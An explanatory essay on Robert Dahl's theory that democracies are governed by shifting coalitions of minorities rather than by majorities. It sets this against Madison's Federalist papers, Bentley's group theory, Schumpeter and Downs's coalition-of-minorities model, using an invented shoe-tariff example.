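# The claim that democracies are ruled by shifting coalitions of minorities

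## Majorities, minorities and the debate Dahl entered

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, argued that majorities in a democracy seldom decide particular policies. In his view, policy comes from bargaining among many groups, each smaller than a majority, and a democracy differs from a dictatorship largely in how many such groups its leaders have to take into account.

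A tariff on imported shoes shows how this can happen. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a country has ten million households, that the tariff costs each of them five dollars a year, and that twenty thousand people in the domestic shoe trade each gain two thousand dollars a year from it. Most households would prefer not to have the tariff, but few will write to a legislator about it, and hardly any will switch parties over five dollars. The shoemakers may well do both. The tariff may therefore pass even though households lose fifty million dollars a year in total and the shoemakers gain only forty million.

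Under majority rule, whichever of two alternatives more citizens prefer becomes policy, so the tariff fails. The shoemakers are an active minority, a group smaller than a majority whose members spend effort, money or votes on one issue. Their preferences have greater intensity than the shoe buyers', meaning that they care more about getting the outcome they prefer. A referendum on the tariff would count preferences without measuring their intensity, since the household with five dollars at stake and the shoemaker with two thousand would each cast one vote.

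A single tariff doesn't show who governs the country, though. A household that cares little about the price of shoes may include a teacher who cares a great deal about school budgets, which may matter little to the shoemakers. Dahl uses the term "minorities rule", in the plural, for government in which policy comes from bargaining among many groups, each smaller than a majority. *Polyarchy & Participation* (Krouse, 1982), a study of how Dahl's thinking changed, quotes him describing the difference between democracy and dictatorship as one between "government by minorities" and "government by a minority". This idea belongs to pluralism, the wider theory that many competing groups share power in a democracy and none of them prevails on every issue.

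### Madison and the majority faction

Suspicion of organised groups is far older than Dahl's book. In a lecture published as *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale* (1984), Dahl described the view that had dominated democratic thought since the Greek city-states. It held that a democracy belonged in a small city, that its citizens should resemble one another in religion, language and wealth, and that citizens who organised to push a special interest were a threat to it. Opponents of the proposed American Constitution objected on these grounds that a republic the size of the United States was absurd. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), written to win New York over to the Constitution, James Madison answered that size was an advantage.

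Madison's subject is faction, which he defines as a number of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a common passion or interest against the rights of other citizens or the lasting interests of the community. The definition includes a moral judgement, because a group with a harmless aim is not a faction however hard it pursues that aim. Anyone who calls the shoemakers a faction has already decided that their tariff wrongs somebody.

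Madison saw no way to remove the causes of faction. A government could abolish the liberty that lets factions form, which he thought worse than faction itself, or it could try to give every citizen the same opinions and interests, which he thought impossible because people reason badly and in their own favour and, above all, own different amounts and kinds of property. Creditors and debtors want different laws about debt. In an example close to the shoe case, landowners and manufacturers would disagree about whether to restrict foreign goods, and probably neither would decide with only justice and the public good in mind. A legislature cannot settle such disputes impartially, as a court might, because legislators belong to the classes whose causes they are judging.

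The remaining option is to control the effects of faction, and Madison treats small and large factions differently. A minority faction can "clog the administration" and disturb the society, but the majority can defeat it "by regular vote". A majority faction can't be outvoted, so popular government lets it sacrifice everyone else's interests. Madison wanted a remedy that kept the government popular.

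Madison relied most on the size of the country as a remedy. In a farming county where most adults owe money, the debtors need only find one another to vote their debts away. If that county is part of a union with ports, workshops and a dozen other farming regions whose troubles differ, a majority of the whole is less likely to share the motive. If it does share it, its members will have trouble discovering their own strength and acting together, especially because people with a dishonest purpose distrust each other. Madison expected a craze for paper money or for cancelling debts to take hold in one state more easily than across the Union.

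He also put some hope in representation. Elected representatives might refine public opinion, and a large republic would offer more good candidates for each seat and make it harder for a bad one to win by trickery. But he acknowledged that men of "factious tempers" could also get elected and then betray the voters.

*The Federalist 51* (1788), published eleven weeks later, adds the argument for divided powers. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but the editors of the ratification documents judge from internal evidence that Madison wrote it.) The people who run each branch of government are to have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. The legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, so the Constitution splits it into two houses whose members are chosen in different ways. The states and the national government also check each other. Madison presents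 most of this as protection against rulers. To protect one part of society against another, he returns to the argument from size. He draws a parallel with religion, where many sects keep any one sect from oppressing the rest, and says that many interests protect civil rights in the same way. In practice, divided powers also restrain a majority faction, which would have to win both houses and the presidency before it could do much harm.

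Madison still expected majorities to rule, but he thought that in a large and varied republic a majority coalition could seldom form except around "justice and the general good". Teaching American History's commentary on *Federalist 51* gives a more cautious version, in which majorities still govern but are unjust less often. The opening chapter of *A Preface to Democratic Theory* describes "Madisonian" theory as an attempted compromise between the power of majorities and the power of minorities. Dahl used the label for his own reconstruction of Madison's view, which held that constitutional checks are necessary to stop a majority or a minority from tyrannising. He thought this theory described modern democracies poorly.

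Madison's argument doesn't account well for the shoe tariff. He gave minority factions only a couple of sentences, reasoning that the majority would outvote them. But a majority can outvote a minority only on a question it votes on, and a general election combines the tariff with many other issues that most voters care about more. Madison also argued that an unjust majority in a large republic would find it hard to discover its strength and act in unison. Ten million scattered households would find it just as hard to unite against the tariff, which helps the shoemakers a little.

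### The group theory of politics

Arthur Bentley treated groups as the whole subject of politics rather than as a political ill. He wrote *The Process of Government* (1908) between 1896 and 1908 while working as a reporter and editor in Chicago, where he felt, as he put it, that all the politics of the country were drifting across his desk. He defined a group as a number of people acting, or tending to act, in a common direction, and he treated a group and its interest as the same thing. This definition dropped Madison's moral test, so people campaigning for honest meat and people campaigning for a bribe both count as groups. Bentley saw government as the process by which such groups press on one another and reach an adjustment.

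Each person belongs to many groups at once. Bentley pictured the citizens of the United States as a solid sphere, with hundreds or thousands of planes cutting through its centre. One plane divides people by religion, another by trade, another by language, and none is the definitive division of the country. His example was the cattle-raisers of 1906, when Congress was considering a law on meat inspection. Every cattle-raiser had an interest as a producer and another as a consumer. Most sided with the producers and opposed the bill, while a much smaller number sided with the president, who wanted it. Because the divisions cross, Bentley expected compromise to be the normal outcome, and he doubted that any society had split into the two hostile classes of socialist theory.

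He also denied that the nation as a whole has an interest that could settle a political question. In his view, someone who says that society needs airy housing for all its citizens is stating the demand of one group, because many landlords and some tenants don't want it. His position was more extreme than that of Madison, whose definition of faction assumes a common interest that a faction can act against.

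Bentley thought a group's success depended on its number, intensity and technique. Technique included everything from blows and bribes to argument and organisation. He thought number alone could carry an ordinary American election, though notoriously not in the former slave states of the South. He wrote that concentrated interest often, and perhaps usually, "enables a minority to rule a majority". That describes most of the shoe case, and he wrote it nearly fifty years before Dahl. Bentley held that only observation reveals intensity, and he warned against mistaking loud talk for it. But an observer who judges a group's intensity by its success cannot then use intensity to explain that success. A usable theory needs a measure of how much people care that is independent of the result.

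In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter criticised what he called the classical doctrine of democracy, in which the people themselves decide issues by electing representatives who carry out their will and so realise the common good. He objected that agreement about ends would not produce agreement about measures, since everyone may want health and still disagree about vaccination. He also argued that the will of the majority fails to represent the people, whom he called "a mosaic" in a passage that the blog Cafe Hayek (2023) reprinted as its *Quotation of the Day*. He instead defined democracy as a method for choosing who decides, in which politicians get the power to decide through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote". If he is right, a party can win a clear majority without a majority having chosen any one of its policies.

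Many writers trace pluralism, including Dahl's, back to Schumpeter, and accuse the pluralists of wanting, as he did, ordinary people to take as little part in politics as possible. The political theorist Hans Blokland rejects this view in the preface to *Pluralism, Democracy, and Political Knowledge*. He says that writers in the early 1970s invented the connection, that others copied it without checking, and that the sociologist Karl Mannheim mattered much more to Dahl. Dahl used the word polyarchy for real governments that meet the conditions of democracy substantially but not fully. In his 1984 lecture, he did say that one of five ways of looking at polyarchy was "very close to that of Schumpeter", but this late acknowledgement of a similarity doesn't establish that Schumpeter influenced him. Krouse also points out that Schumpeter replaced one definition of democracy with another, whereas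 Dahl kept political equality and popular sovereignty as the ideal and used a separate word for governments that fall short of it.

Dahl's own account of his reading suggests another influence, a seminar he took as a student at Yale in 1936–37. It covered British and European writers who had attacked the idea of the all-powerful state, among them Harold Laski, who was using "pluralism" for the alternative by 1917. In *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953), Dahl and the economist Charles Lindblom borrowed the word for a society with many different organisations that largely run their own affairs. They thought polyarchy needed this condition, but the idea fell short of a theory of who wins. Dahl later complained that "pluralist theory" had become a mixture of opinions that hostile critics had partly put together.

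David Truman's *The Governmental Process* (1951) revived Bentley's approach five years before Dahl's book. According to Wikisum's summary, a set of unsigned notes by graduate students, Truman placed conflict between interest groups at the centre of politics and thought their competition helped policy-making. He also gave government its own role, which was to set the conditions under which groups act. Truman's account adds that groups take action when they are threatened. The shoemakers may do nothing for years and then mobilise when someone proposes to repeal the tariff, so a count of the groups active on any given day will miss some that matter.

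### Do they, could they, should they?

Arguments about majority rule tend to run together three questions that have separate answers.

Whether majorities decide policy is a question of fact. Answering it requires evidence of what citizens wanted and what governments did, and the answer may differ between policy areas, such as tariffs and war.

Whether majorities could decide policy depends partly on voters and partly on institutions. Shoe buyers could vote down the tariff in a referendum, so their defeat in the legislature doesn't show that they are powerless. Schumpeter's vaccination example raises a deeper doubt, because a public that agrees only on wanting health has not yet agreed on a policy for anyone to carry out.

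Whether majorities should decide is a moral question. Madison feared majority factions because he thought majorities could get their way. Readers who share his fear may be relieved to learn that majorities seldom do, while others may accept the same facts and find them scandalous.

Dahl had trouble keeping description and approval apart. He insisted that his book described existing governments and, separately, set out an ideal to judge them by, and in its last chapter he declined to say whether the American system was desirable. But Krouse points out that in the same chapter Dahl calls it "no mean thing" that an active and legitimate group in America will probably get an effective hearing at some stage. This understated praise doesn't make the description false, but it helps explain why so many critics read Dahl as a defender of the system he was describing.

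There are three main positions on who in fact governs democracies. Dahl's is that many minorities do, with different groups prevailing on different issues. Some political scientists hold instead that majorities govern, because policy ends up close to what most citizens want even when small groups do most of the visible work. Others agree with Dahl that minorities govern, but argue that the same few win repeatedly because groups start with very unequal money and organisation.

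## Dahl's argument that minorities govern

Dahl reached his conclusion in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* by rejecting two older theories of democracy and replacing them with a description of existing governments.

1. Madison wanted a republic without tyranny, but his theory offers no usable test of which governments are tyrannical.
2. A constitutional separation of powers is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent tyranny. Social conditions matter more.
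3. The usual rival to Madison's theory, which Dahl calls "populistic" democracy, makes majority rule the whole of democracy. It states an ideal and explains nothing about existing governments.
4. Eight conditions would together realise that ideal. No country meets all of them, but some come close enough to count as polyarchies.
5. Even in a polyarchy, an election seldom reveals what a majority wants on a particular policy.
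6. Elections and party competition still matter, because they increase the number and variety of minorities that leaders have to heed.
7. Those minorities bargain over alternatives that a wider agreement in society has already narrowed.

The claim that minorities govern rests mostly on the last three steps, and someone who prefers Madison's theory to Dahl's could accept all three. (The list leaves out chapter 4, on intensity, which asks whether any rule can protect a minority that cares a great deal from a majority that hardly cares.)

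### What counts as tyranny

Dahl conceded that it was "a little unfair" to treat Madison as a theorist, since Madison was "up to his ears in politics" and wrote to persuade. Dahl supplied the assumptions that Madison had left out, then examined the logic of the resulting argument.

In *The Federalist 47*, Madison defined tyranny as the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands, whether those of one person, a few or many. Separating the powers then prevents tyranny by definition, which Dahl thought made Madison's claim trivial. He therefore gave Madison a different definition, on which tyranny is "every severe deprivation of a natural right", and turned the original one into a prediction that people who hold all three powers will deprive others of their rights because they face no external check.

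Dahl could not define two terms in the new definition precisely, "natural right" and "severe". Madison's contemporaries agreed about natural rights in the abstract but disagreed about particular cases, and none of them explained how far a government could limit a right before the deprivation became severe. The closest Dahl came to a criterion was consent. Madison and his contemporaries probably considered any limit on a natural right severe if the holder had not consented to it.

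The shoe tariff shows that this settles little. If keeping one's earnings is a natural right, then a tariff that takes five dollars from a household that never agreed to it is tyranny, and so is almost every tax. If the right is narrower, somebody has to decide what it covers, and shoe buyers and shoemakers will disagree.

Dahl also pointed out that only experience can test whether unchecked people tyrannise. Madison offered examples from Greek and Roman history and a view of human nature that was common at the Constitutional Convention. Benjamin Franklin, for example, said there that the love of power and the love of money powerfully influence human affairs. Even if Franklin was right, his view doesn't establish how strong a check has to be.

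Under Dahl's version of the definition, the size of the ruling group doesn't matter. Madison quoted Thomas Jefferson's remark that 173 despots would be as oppressive as one. Yet Dahl noticed that Madison and his allies worried far more about the legislature, which they saw as the majority's stronghold, than about the executive. They expected the executive to be the stronghold of the wealthy few, but Dahl thought events had proved them wrong.

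### Why constitutional checks are not enough

Dahl defined an external check as any reward or penalty, or the expectation of one, that comes from someone other than the person it restrains. A hostile Senate fits this definition, but so do an election, a strike and the contempt of one's neighbours. A separation of powers is therefore only one way to restrain a ruler, and a country might be able to rely on the others instead. Dahl counted Great Britain as a polyarchy, although its cabinet leads the majority in the legislature that Madison would have wanted to check it.

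Dahl cited the history of "numerous Latin-American states" to show that a separation of powers is not sufficient either. In "Polyarchal Democracy", the book's third chapter, he concluded that no constitution can produce a republic without tyranny where certain social prerequisites are missing. He wrote that Americans admire the constitutional separation of powers and overlook the "social separation of powers". The Latin American cases show that a written constitution can fail, but showing that constitutions made no difference in the countries where democracy lasted would require comparing similar societies with different constitutions.

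Dahl took the same view of the United States. According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of unsigned student notes, he called it "an obvious reversal of the relation" to credit the constitution with keeping the country democratic. He found it more plausible that the constitution had survived because the society was democratic. But he thought that constitutional rules affect which groups have the advantage, and that groups fight over the rules for this reason. For example, if most shoemakers lived in a few thinly populated states, a Senate with two seats for every state would help them keep their tariff.

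Dahl disagreed with Madison more about means than about ends. *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, a later essay on the book, says that Dahl defends polyarchy as a way to ensure that nobody holds unchecked power, and that the moral basis of this defence comes from the Madisonian system he rejected. That reading fits his argument, because when he finally explains what is good about having many minorities in politics, he emphasises restraint more than carrying out the people's will.

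### Majority rule as an ideal

Populistic theory favors the majority in Madison's compromise. It derives the principle of majority rule, which Dahl calls the Rule, from two goals, popular sovereignty and political equality. His main complaint was that the theory is "no more than an exercise in axiomatics". Someone who accepts the two goals has to accept the Rule, but the deduction doesn't show whether any government follows it, or what conditions a country would have to meet before its government could.

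It is hard to tell whether an organisation follows the Rule, even with a full count of votes. Suppose a town council votes six to three to build a road. If the mayor was one of the six, and the council would have dropped the road had she been one of the three, then the mayor decided and a majority happened to agree with her. Dahl's test for political equality is interchangeability, which means that the outcome would stay the same if equal numbers of people changed sides. An observer can't establish this from one decision and needs to look at many.

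Studies of national policy face the same difficulty as the council example. A researcher who finds that a policy matches what most citizens want still has to ask whether it would have changed if the majority had wanted something else.

The Rule also ignores intensity, meaning how strongly people feel. Dahl saw no practical way around this, because comparing intensity between people would run into "a morass of obstacles". He therefore set intensity aside while he worked out how to recognise majority rule, and came back to it in the following chapter.

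### The eight conditions of polyarchy

Dahl next asked what an observer would have to see to conclude that an organisation followed the Rule as fully as possible. He began with three requirements for the vote itself. Everyone should vote, every vote should count the same, and the alternative with the most votes should win. He noted that a dictatorship's plebiscite can meet these requirements better than an American election does. A peasant who votes for the dictator may even be expressing a real preference, if the only other choice he sees is "a journey to Siberia". So Dahl added requirements for what happens before the vote, after it and between elections. In plain words, the eight conditions are these.

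1. Every member votes, or does whatever else counts as expressing a preference.
2. Each person's vote has the same weight.
3. The alternative with the most votes wins.
4. Any member who prefers an alternative that is missing from the ballot can add it.
5. All members have the same information about the alternatives.
6. The leaders or policies with the most votes replace those with fewer.
7. Officials carry out the orders of the people whom the voters elected.
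8. Between elections, leaders either carry out what the last election settled or make new decisions in a way that meets the first seven conditions, or do both.

The fourth condition excludes the plebiscite, and the sixth excludes a regime that holds a fair vote and then ignores it. The fifth is the most demanding because it requires everyone to have the same information. A shoemaker may have followed tariff bills for twenty years while a shoe buyer has never heard of them, and no country has come close to closing such gaps.

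Dahl declared "dogmatically" that no organisation with more than a handful of members had ever met all eight conditions or was likely to. Some organisations do count votes equally, declare the top choice the winner and install it, but they only approximate the other conditions. He therefore treated each condition as one end of a scale and called organisations that score high enough polyarchies. He admitted that nobody had measured the scales or knew how to weigh one against another, and that any cut-off would be partly arbitrary.

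Dahl gave examples instead of measurements. His polyarchies include Great Britain, the Scandinavian countries, France, Italy, Mexico and the United States, as well as the American states, some trade unions and many parent-teacher associations. He thought there were certainly more than a hundred polyarchies and probably more than a thousand.

Some of these are doubtful cases. One party had won every presidential election in Mexico since 1929, and the Southern states of the United States still kept most of their Black citizens from voting, plainly breaching the first condition. A measured scale might have put such places below the threshold for polyarchy. Dahl said that his polyarchies included organisations that "Western political scientists would ordinarily call democratic", and in practice this convention had more influence on which countries counted as polyarchies than the eight conditions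 did. His later claims about polyarchies are therefore about a group of countries that his profession had largely picked out beforehand.

### What an election reveals

Dahl argued in chapter 5 that elections reveal little about what majorities want on particular policies. Three decades later, he applied the argument to real elections in a lecture on what he called the myth of the presidential mandate.

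On election night in 1980, the vice-president-elect, George H. W. Bush, called Ronald Reagan's victory a mandate for peace, freedom, prosperity, opportunity, compassionate leadership and hope. In *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, Dahl (1988) noted that Reagan had won 50.9 percent of the vote, then set out the theory behind such claims. According to the theory, an election gives the winner legal authority and shows that he was the first choice of more voters than any other candidate. It also shows that a clear majority chose him because of his policies and want him to pursue them, so his policies should prevail when Congress disagrees. Dahl accepted that an election confers legal authority and reveals voters' first choices, but he rejected the inference that a vote for a candidate is a vote for the candidate's policies. Without that inference, Congress has no reason to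 defer to the president's policies.

A ballot records which candidate a voter chose, but not why. In an invented example, 51 of every 100 voters choose the challenger, but 15 of them only want to be rid of the president. That leaves 36 who may have voted for the challenger's programme. But some of the 49 who voted against the challenger may like his tax plan, so the election result is consistent with support for the plan being well below 51% or well above it.

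Presidents claimed mandates long before anyone could check such claims. In Dahl's account, Andrew Jackson was the first to do so. In 1832 he vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Bank of the United States, then won re-election in a campaign about the bank. Even his opponents privately saw the result as close to a popular ratification of the veto. Jackson's case is about as favourable to the mandate theory as an election can be, because one question dominated the campaign, whereas most elections raise dozens.

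Woodrow Wilson, then still a political scientist, took the theory further in 1908, writing that the president is the only national voice because members of Congress represent localities. Dahl thought this view did harm because it treats the interests Congress represents as narrow and selfish, and lets the groups that benefit from a president's policies present their own interests as the nation's.

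Opinion surveys can show why people voted as they did, which ballots do not record. The political scientist Stanley Kelley had made this argument in *Interpreting Elections* (1983), the book Dahl relied on for most of his evidence. The 1940 presidential election was the first that researchers studied systematically with surveys. Dahl concluded that no president before then had the evidence to support a claim to a mandate. Later presidents could have had it in principle, but they claimed mandates within days of the vote, years before the careful analyses came out.

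Kelley's analyses seldom supported presidents' claims to a mandate. Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972 both won landslides, and large majorities of the people who cared about the issues supported some of their main policies. Yet no more than 21 percent of respondents mentioned any one of these policies as a reason to like Johnson, Nixon or their parties, so it is hard to argue that voters elected either man to get a particular policy. The same surveys did show a good deal of support for what the winners intended to do, which means a president can lack a mandate and still be doing what most people want.

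According to Kelley, a substantial share of Reagan's voters in 1980 were more interested in voting against Jimmy Carter than for Reagan, and the surveys showed no deep shift towards conservatism. Dahl also emphasized that Reagan won 50.9 percent of the vote. That figure understates his victory, because a third candidate took part of the vote and Carter finished almost ten points behind, but even a wider margin would not have shown why people voted for Reagan. Dahl's best evidence against a mandate comes from the elections to Congress. In 1984, Reagan won by a landslide, but Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives took 52 percent of the vote, so treating both results as mandates would mean that voters had endorsed opposite policies on the same day.

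Dahl thought that winning an election gives a president only the legitimate authority and the opportunity to try to get his policies adopted by constitutional means. Members of Congress gain the same. Any of them may argue that a majority supports a given policy, but none has a special right to announce what the election meant.

Dahl's argument that elections reveal little about what the majority wants supports only part of his larger claim. A government might still learn what the majority wants from opinion polls, and might act on it for fear of losing the next election. Dahl's evidence shows that voters don't choose most policies by voting for candidates, but it doesn't show how often they get the policies they would have chosen.

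### Government by a minority and government by minorities

Dahl thought that elections make a country different from one without them, even if they don't carry instructions from the majority. He argued that elections and constant competition between politicians and parties together increase the "size, number, and variety of minorities" that leaders must take into account. In the passage that Krouse quotes, he described the difference between democracy and dictatorship as one between government by minorities and government by a minority, rather than between government by a majority and government by a minority.

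A dictator, too, needs supporters. He won't last if he loses the army, the police and the ruling party's officials, so he attends to what they want, but he can ignore schoolteachers as long as they stay quiet. A party that has to win elections can't safely ignore groups in this way, because it can't be sure which ones will give it its margin of victory, and its rivals will court any group it neglects. Shoemakers, teachers, importers and retired people therefore all get a hearing from some party, though most of these groups never come close to being a majority.

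Dahl doubted that a numerical majority could do much more than vote, because he considered it incapable of coordinated action. The groups within it can act because they have officers, money and members who attend meetings. For example, a shoemakers' association meets every month and can discuss the shoe tariff, while the 51 percent who voted for the winner of an election don't meet afterwards to consider it.

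Madison feared the majority, but Dahl thought the practical question had turned out to be how far various minorities would frustrate one another's ambitions while most adults acquiesced or took no interest. Households that buy shoes are a majority of this kind. Each loses five dollars a year to the shoemakers, who are one five-hundredth as numerous, and if anything stops the shoemakers from asking for more, it is likely to be another minority, such as the importers.

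The contrast between rule by one minority and rule by many is a matter of degree, and Dahl presented it that way. He wrote that it comes close to being the distinction between dictatorship and democracy, but he didn't claim that all minorities count equally or have the same control over decisions. His test is therefore easy to pass. A country where the same ten groups win every dispute has government by minorities, just as a country with ten thousand shifting groups does. Critics who accused Dahl of defending rule by an elite pressed this point, and he later went to New Haven to find out whether the winners there varied from issue to issue.

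### The limits within which groups bargain

Dahl thought that minorities govern within limits set by an underlying agreement on policy among most of the politically active members of a society. This agreement rules out most alternatives before any group begins to bargain. Wikisum quotes him as saying that the alternatives in dispute "have already been winnowed down". Politicians usually share the agreement, and those who ignore it can expect to lose their seats.

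In the shoe case, legislators might argue over whether the tariff should be ten or twenty percent. None of them proposes banning foreign shoes or having the state take over the shoe factories, because anyone who did would lose the next election. A majority can thus limit the range of policies without holding a vote, while leaving shoemakers and importers to fight over the exact tariff.

Agreement also sustains political competition. In his chapter on polyarchy, Dahl proposed that a polyarchy depends on how widely people accept its eight conditions as norms, and that this acceptance depends on what they learn from families, schools, churches and newspapers. He added that this training works less well where people disagree sharply about policy, because those who suffer badly under the rules will come to oppose them. He admitted that agreement also affects training, since a society that disagrees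 about the norms will teach some of its children conflicting ones. He presented these claims as hypotheses with considerable evidence, although the argument requires a way to measure agreement, which he didn't have.

The narrower the limits on what most citizens will tolerate, the weaker the claim that minorities govern. If most citizens would tolerate any shoe tariff between zero and two percent, the shoemakers gain little by getting their way, and the outcome is close to what majority rule would have produced. If citizens would tolerate anything up to sixty percent, the shoemakers are setting trade policy. Dahl offered no way to measure how wide the limits are, so his description fits both cases.

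There is also some doubt about who agrees. Dahl attributed the agreement to the politically active, and he considered voters the key part of that group. A majority of the politically active need not be a majority of adults, and in the American South of 1956 it plainly was not. Narrow political debate does not establish agreement either, since an alternative may be missing because most people reject it or because nobody with any influence has raised it. Survey questions about the missing alternatives could help distinguish these cases.

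### Who counts as active and legitimate

Dahl's most favourable statement about American government is that any "active and legitimate group" has a high probability of making itself heard effectively at some stage of a decision. By Krouse's count, the statement appears three times in the book. Each qualification weakens the claim. A group can be heard without getting what it wants, and a hearing "at some stage" may come after the important choices have been made. Dahl doesn't say how high a "high probability" is. The words "active" and "legitimate" weaken the claim most, because they determine which groups it covers.

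"Active" leaves out everyone who has an interest in a decision but does nothing about it, which in the tariff case means nearly all of the ten million households. Dahl knew that political activity rises with income and education. In the chapter on polyarchy he described poor Americans as "triply barred" from anything like equal control over policy. They take less part in politics, have less access to money and organisation, and Madison's constitutional checks obstruct them. He also wrote that by their passivity the poor and uneducated "disfranchise themselves", which makes inactivity sound like a choice.

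In *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), Carole Pateman objected to this treatment of apathy, which she found in most democratic theory of the period. If apathy were part of human nature, she reasoned, it should occur about equally in every class. But it is concentrated among poorer citizens, so she thought theorists should ask whether people had learned from institutions, above all the workplace, that their efforts would make no difference. If she is right, a political system helps determine which groups become active, and it deserves less credit for responding to those that do.

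"Legitimate" raises a similar difficulty. An active group can still get no hearing if the people in power consider it unacceptable. In 1954 Congress passed a law that stripped the Communist Party of its legal rights. When Black citizens in Montgomery, Alabama, organised a bus boycott in December 1955, the local authorities indicted its leaders. The boycotters were certainly active, but their legitimacy depended on who judged it, since the Supreme Court ruled against bus segregation the following year.

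The word "legitimate" needs a definition that doesn't depend on whether a group gets a hearing. Otherwise, any group that failed to get one could be called illegitimate, and no failure could count against Dahl's statement. With an independent test, such as whether most citizens think a group has a right to press its demands, evidence could refute the statement. But the statement would also be less reassuring, because the groups that most need a hearing are often the ones most citizens don't want to listen to.

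### Dahl's second thoughts

*A Preface to Democratic Theory, Expanded Edition* appeared in 2006, fifty years after the original, with a new foreword and a long afterword on Madison. Dahl had come to see Madison as much more favourable to majority rule than the "Madisonian" theory in the book's first chapter. He also acknowledged that his justification of the majority principle had been incomplete.

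Dahl's change of mind about Madison does little to weaken his 1956 argument. He had said from the start that he was examining a style of reasoning and had added some of its assumptions himself. Americans who wanted constitutional checks on majorities did reason this way, whatever Madison came to believe. But the change does make it harder to contrast Madison with majority rule as neatly as the book's first two chapters do.

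Dahl's admission about the majority principle bears more on whether majorities should decide than on whether they do. The eight conditions describe what it would take to follow the Rule, and they rest on the assumption that political equality and popular sovereignty lead to it. Anyone fully defending the Rule would also have to explain why 51 people should prevail over 49 when the 49 care far more about the result, or when the 51 would take away something the 49 can't do without.

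## How minorities with strong views defeat a majority

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs described how a candidate can win an election by taking the unpopular side of every issue. The candidate's supporters form a coalition of minorities. Each group holds a minority view on the issue it cares about most, but together they make up a majority of voters. Downs took the idea of democracy as a contest for votes from Schumpeter, and he assumed that parties will offer whatever policies win them office.

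Suppose shoemakers in a small country want a tariff on imported shoes, fishers want subsidised fuel, and farmers want cheap irrigation water. Each group makes up 20% of voters and opposes what the other two want. The remaining 40% oppose all three demands, so 80% of voters oppose each demand.

The government rejects all three demands, and a challenger promises to grant them. A shoemaker who votes for the challenger gets the tariff but has to put up with the fuel and water subsidies. The shoemaker will accept this if the tariff matters more to them than the two subsidies together. If the fishers and farmers feel the same way about their own issues, the challenger wins by 60% to 40% and enacts three policies, each of which 80% of voters oppose.

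The government took the popular side of every issue because any other programme would have been easier to beat. If it had granted the shoe tariff and refused the subsidies, the challenger could have copied its programme but dropped the tariff. The tariff would then have been the only difference between them, and the challenger would have won by 80% to 20%. Chirat and Hédoin (2023), in *Toward an economic theory of populism*, summarise Downs's advice that a government which knows what voters want should adopt the choices most of them prefer. They add that this doesn't guarantee victory, because "coalitions of dissenters" can still form.

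The challenger is no safer after winning. At the next election, an opponent could promise to keep the cheap water and abolish the tariff and the fuel subsidy. The farmers would keep what they care about most and get rid of two policies they dislike, so they would join the 40% who oppose everything, and the opponent would win by 60% to 40%. A candidate who rejected all three demands would then beat that opponent by 80% to 20%, and the country would return to its original policies.

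In *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (1992), the political scientist Nicholas Miller assumes that each voter's view on one issue doesn't depend on how the others are decided. He proves that, under this assumption, only the programme that takes the majority side on every issue can beat every other programme in a two-way contest. If a coalition of minorities can beat that programme, then every possible programme loses to some other.

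Sixty percent of voters preferred the challenger's programme to the government's, so it is also slightly misleading to say that the majority lost. The challenger wins a majority vote between the two programmes but would lose a separate vote on every issue. Anyone who thinks that the majority should govern has to decide which kind of vote they mean.

### What holds the coalition together

Miller works through the case of two issues, where each member of Downs's coalition sides with the majority on one issue and with the minority on the other. Some members must dissent on the first issue and the rest on the second. Each must care more about the issue on which they dissent, and together they must make up a majority of voters.

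The last requirement is impossible to meet with two issues and majorities of 80%, because the dissenters make up only 40% of voters even if nobody dissents twice. A third issue brings them to 60%, but only because the shoemakers, fishers and farmers are separate groups. If views on the three issues were unrelated, so that a shoemaker was as likely as anyone else to want cheap water, some voters would dissent two or three times and only about 49% would dissent on any issue. If the same 20% held all three minority views, the challenger would get 20% of the vote.

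If voters' opinions on the issues were unrelated, a candidate could look for a fourth issue with an 80% majority, which would raise the share of voters with at least one minority view to 59%. But to support the candidate, a voter with only one minority view would then have to care about that issue more than about the other three combined, instead of the other two.

Strength of feeling matters as much as numbers. Suppose each shoemaker values getting the tariff at 5 and keeping out each of the two subsidies at 2. The challenger's programme is then worth 5 to the shoemaker and the government's is worth 4. If the 2s rise to 3s, the government's programme is worth 6, and the shoemaker votes for the government. If the fishers and farmers do the same, this modest change in how people feel about other groups' demands turns the challenger's 60% to 40% victory into a unanimous defeat.

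According to the notes on *An Economic Theory of Democracy* on Dominic Ricottone's wiki, Downs's model assumes that voters care more about an issue when they are in the minority on it, but a majority with strong views still almost always gets its way. He thought that in practice voters mostly agree about which issues matter and what should be done about them, so both parties converge on the popular positions. A coalition of minorities therefore threatens governments mainly on issues where the majority does not feel strongly.

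His early chapters also assume that parties know exactly what voters want. Later he gave them only estimates, which makes the challenger's strategy far riskier. A pollster can find out fairly easily that 20% of voters want a shoe tariff, but finding out whether they would accept two subsidies to get it is harder. A challenger who mistakes a 3 for a 2 loses everyone. Political scientists have had to study actual votes to learn how often intense minorities win.

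### Whether the minorities' victory does good

To judge the result, one also needs to know how much the other 40% of voters care. Suppose they value each issue at 1, so the government's programme is worth 3 to each of them and the challenger's is worth nothing. The table gives the totals per 100 voters, first with the dissenters valuing each of the other groups' issues at 2 and then at 1.

| Dissenters' value for each other issue | Programme | 60 dissenters | 40 other voters | Total |
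| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Challenger's | 60 × 5 = 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 2 | Government's | 60 × 4 = 240 | 40 × 3 = 120 | 360 |
| 1 | Challenger's | 60 × 5 = 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 1 | Government's | 60 × 2 = 120 | 40 × 3 = 120 | 240 |

When the dissenters value the other issues at 2, the challenger's victory does more harm than good, because the dissenters gain 1 each, or 60 in total, and the other voters lose 120 in total. When the dissenters value those issues at 1, they gain 3 each, or 180 in total, which outweighs the other voters' loss of 120. The challenger wins by 60% to 40% in both cases, so the vote count doesn't indicate whether the victory did more good than harm.

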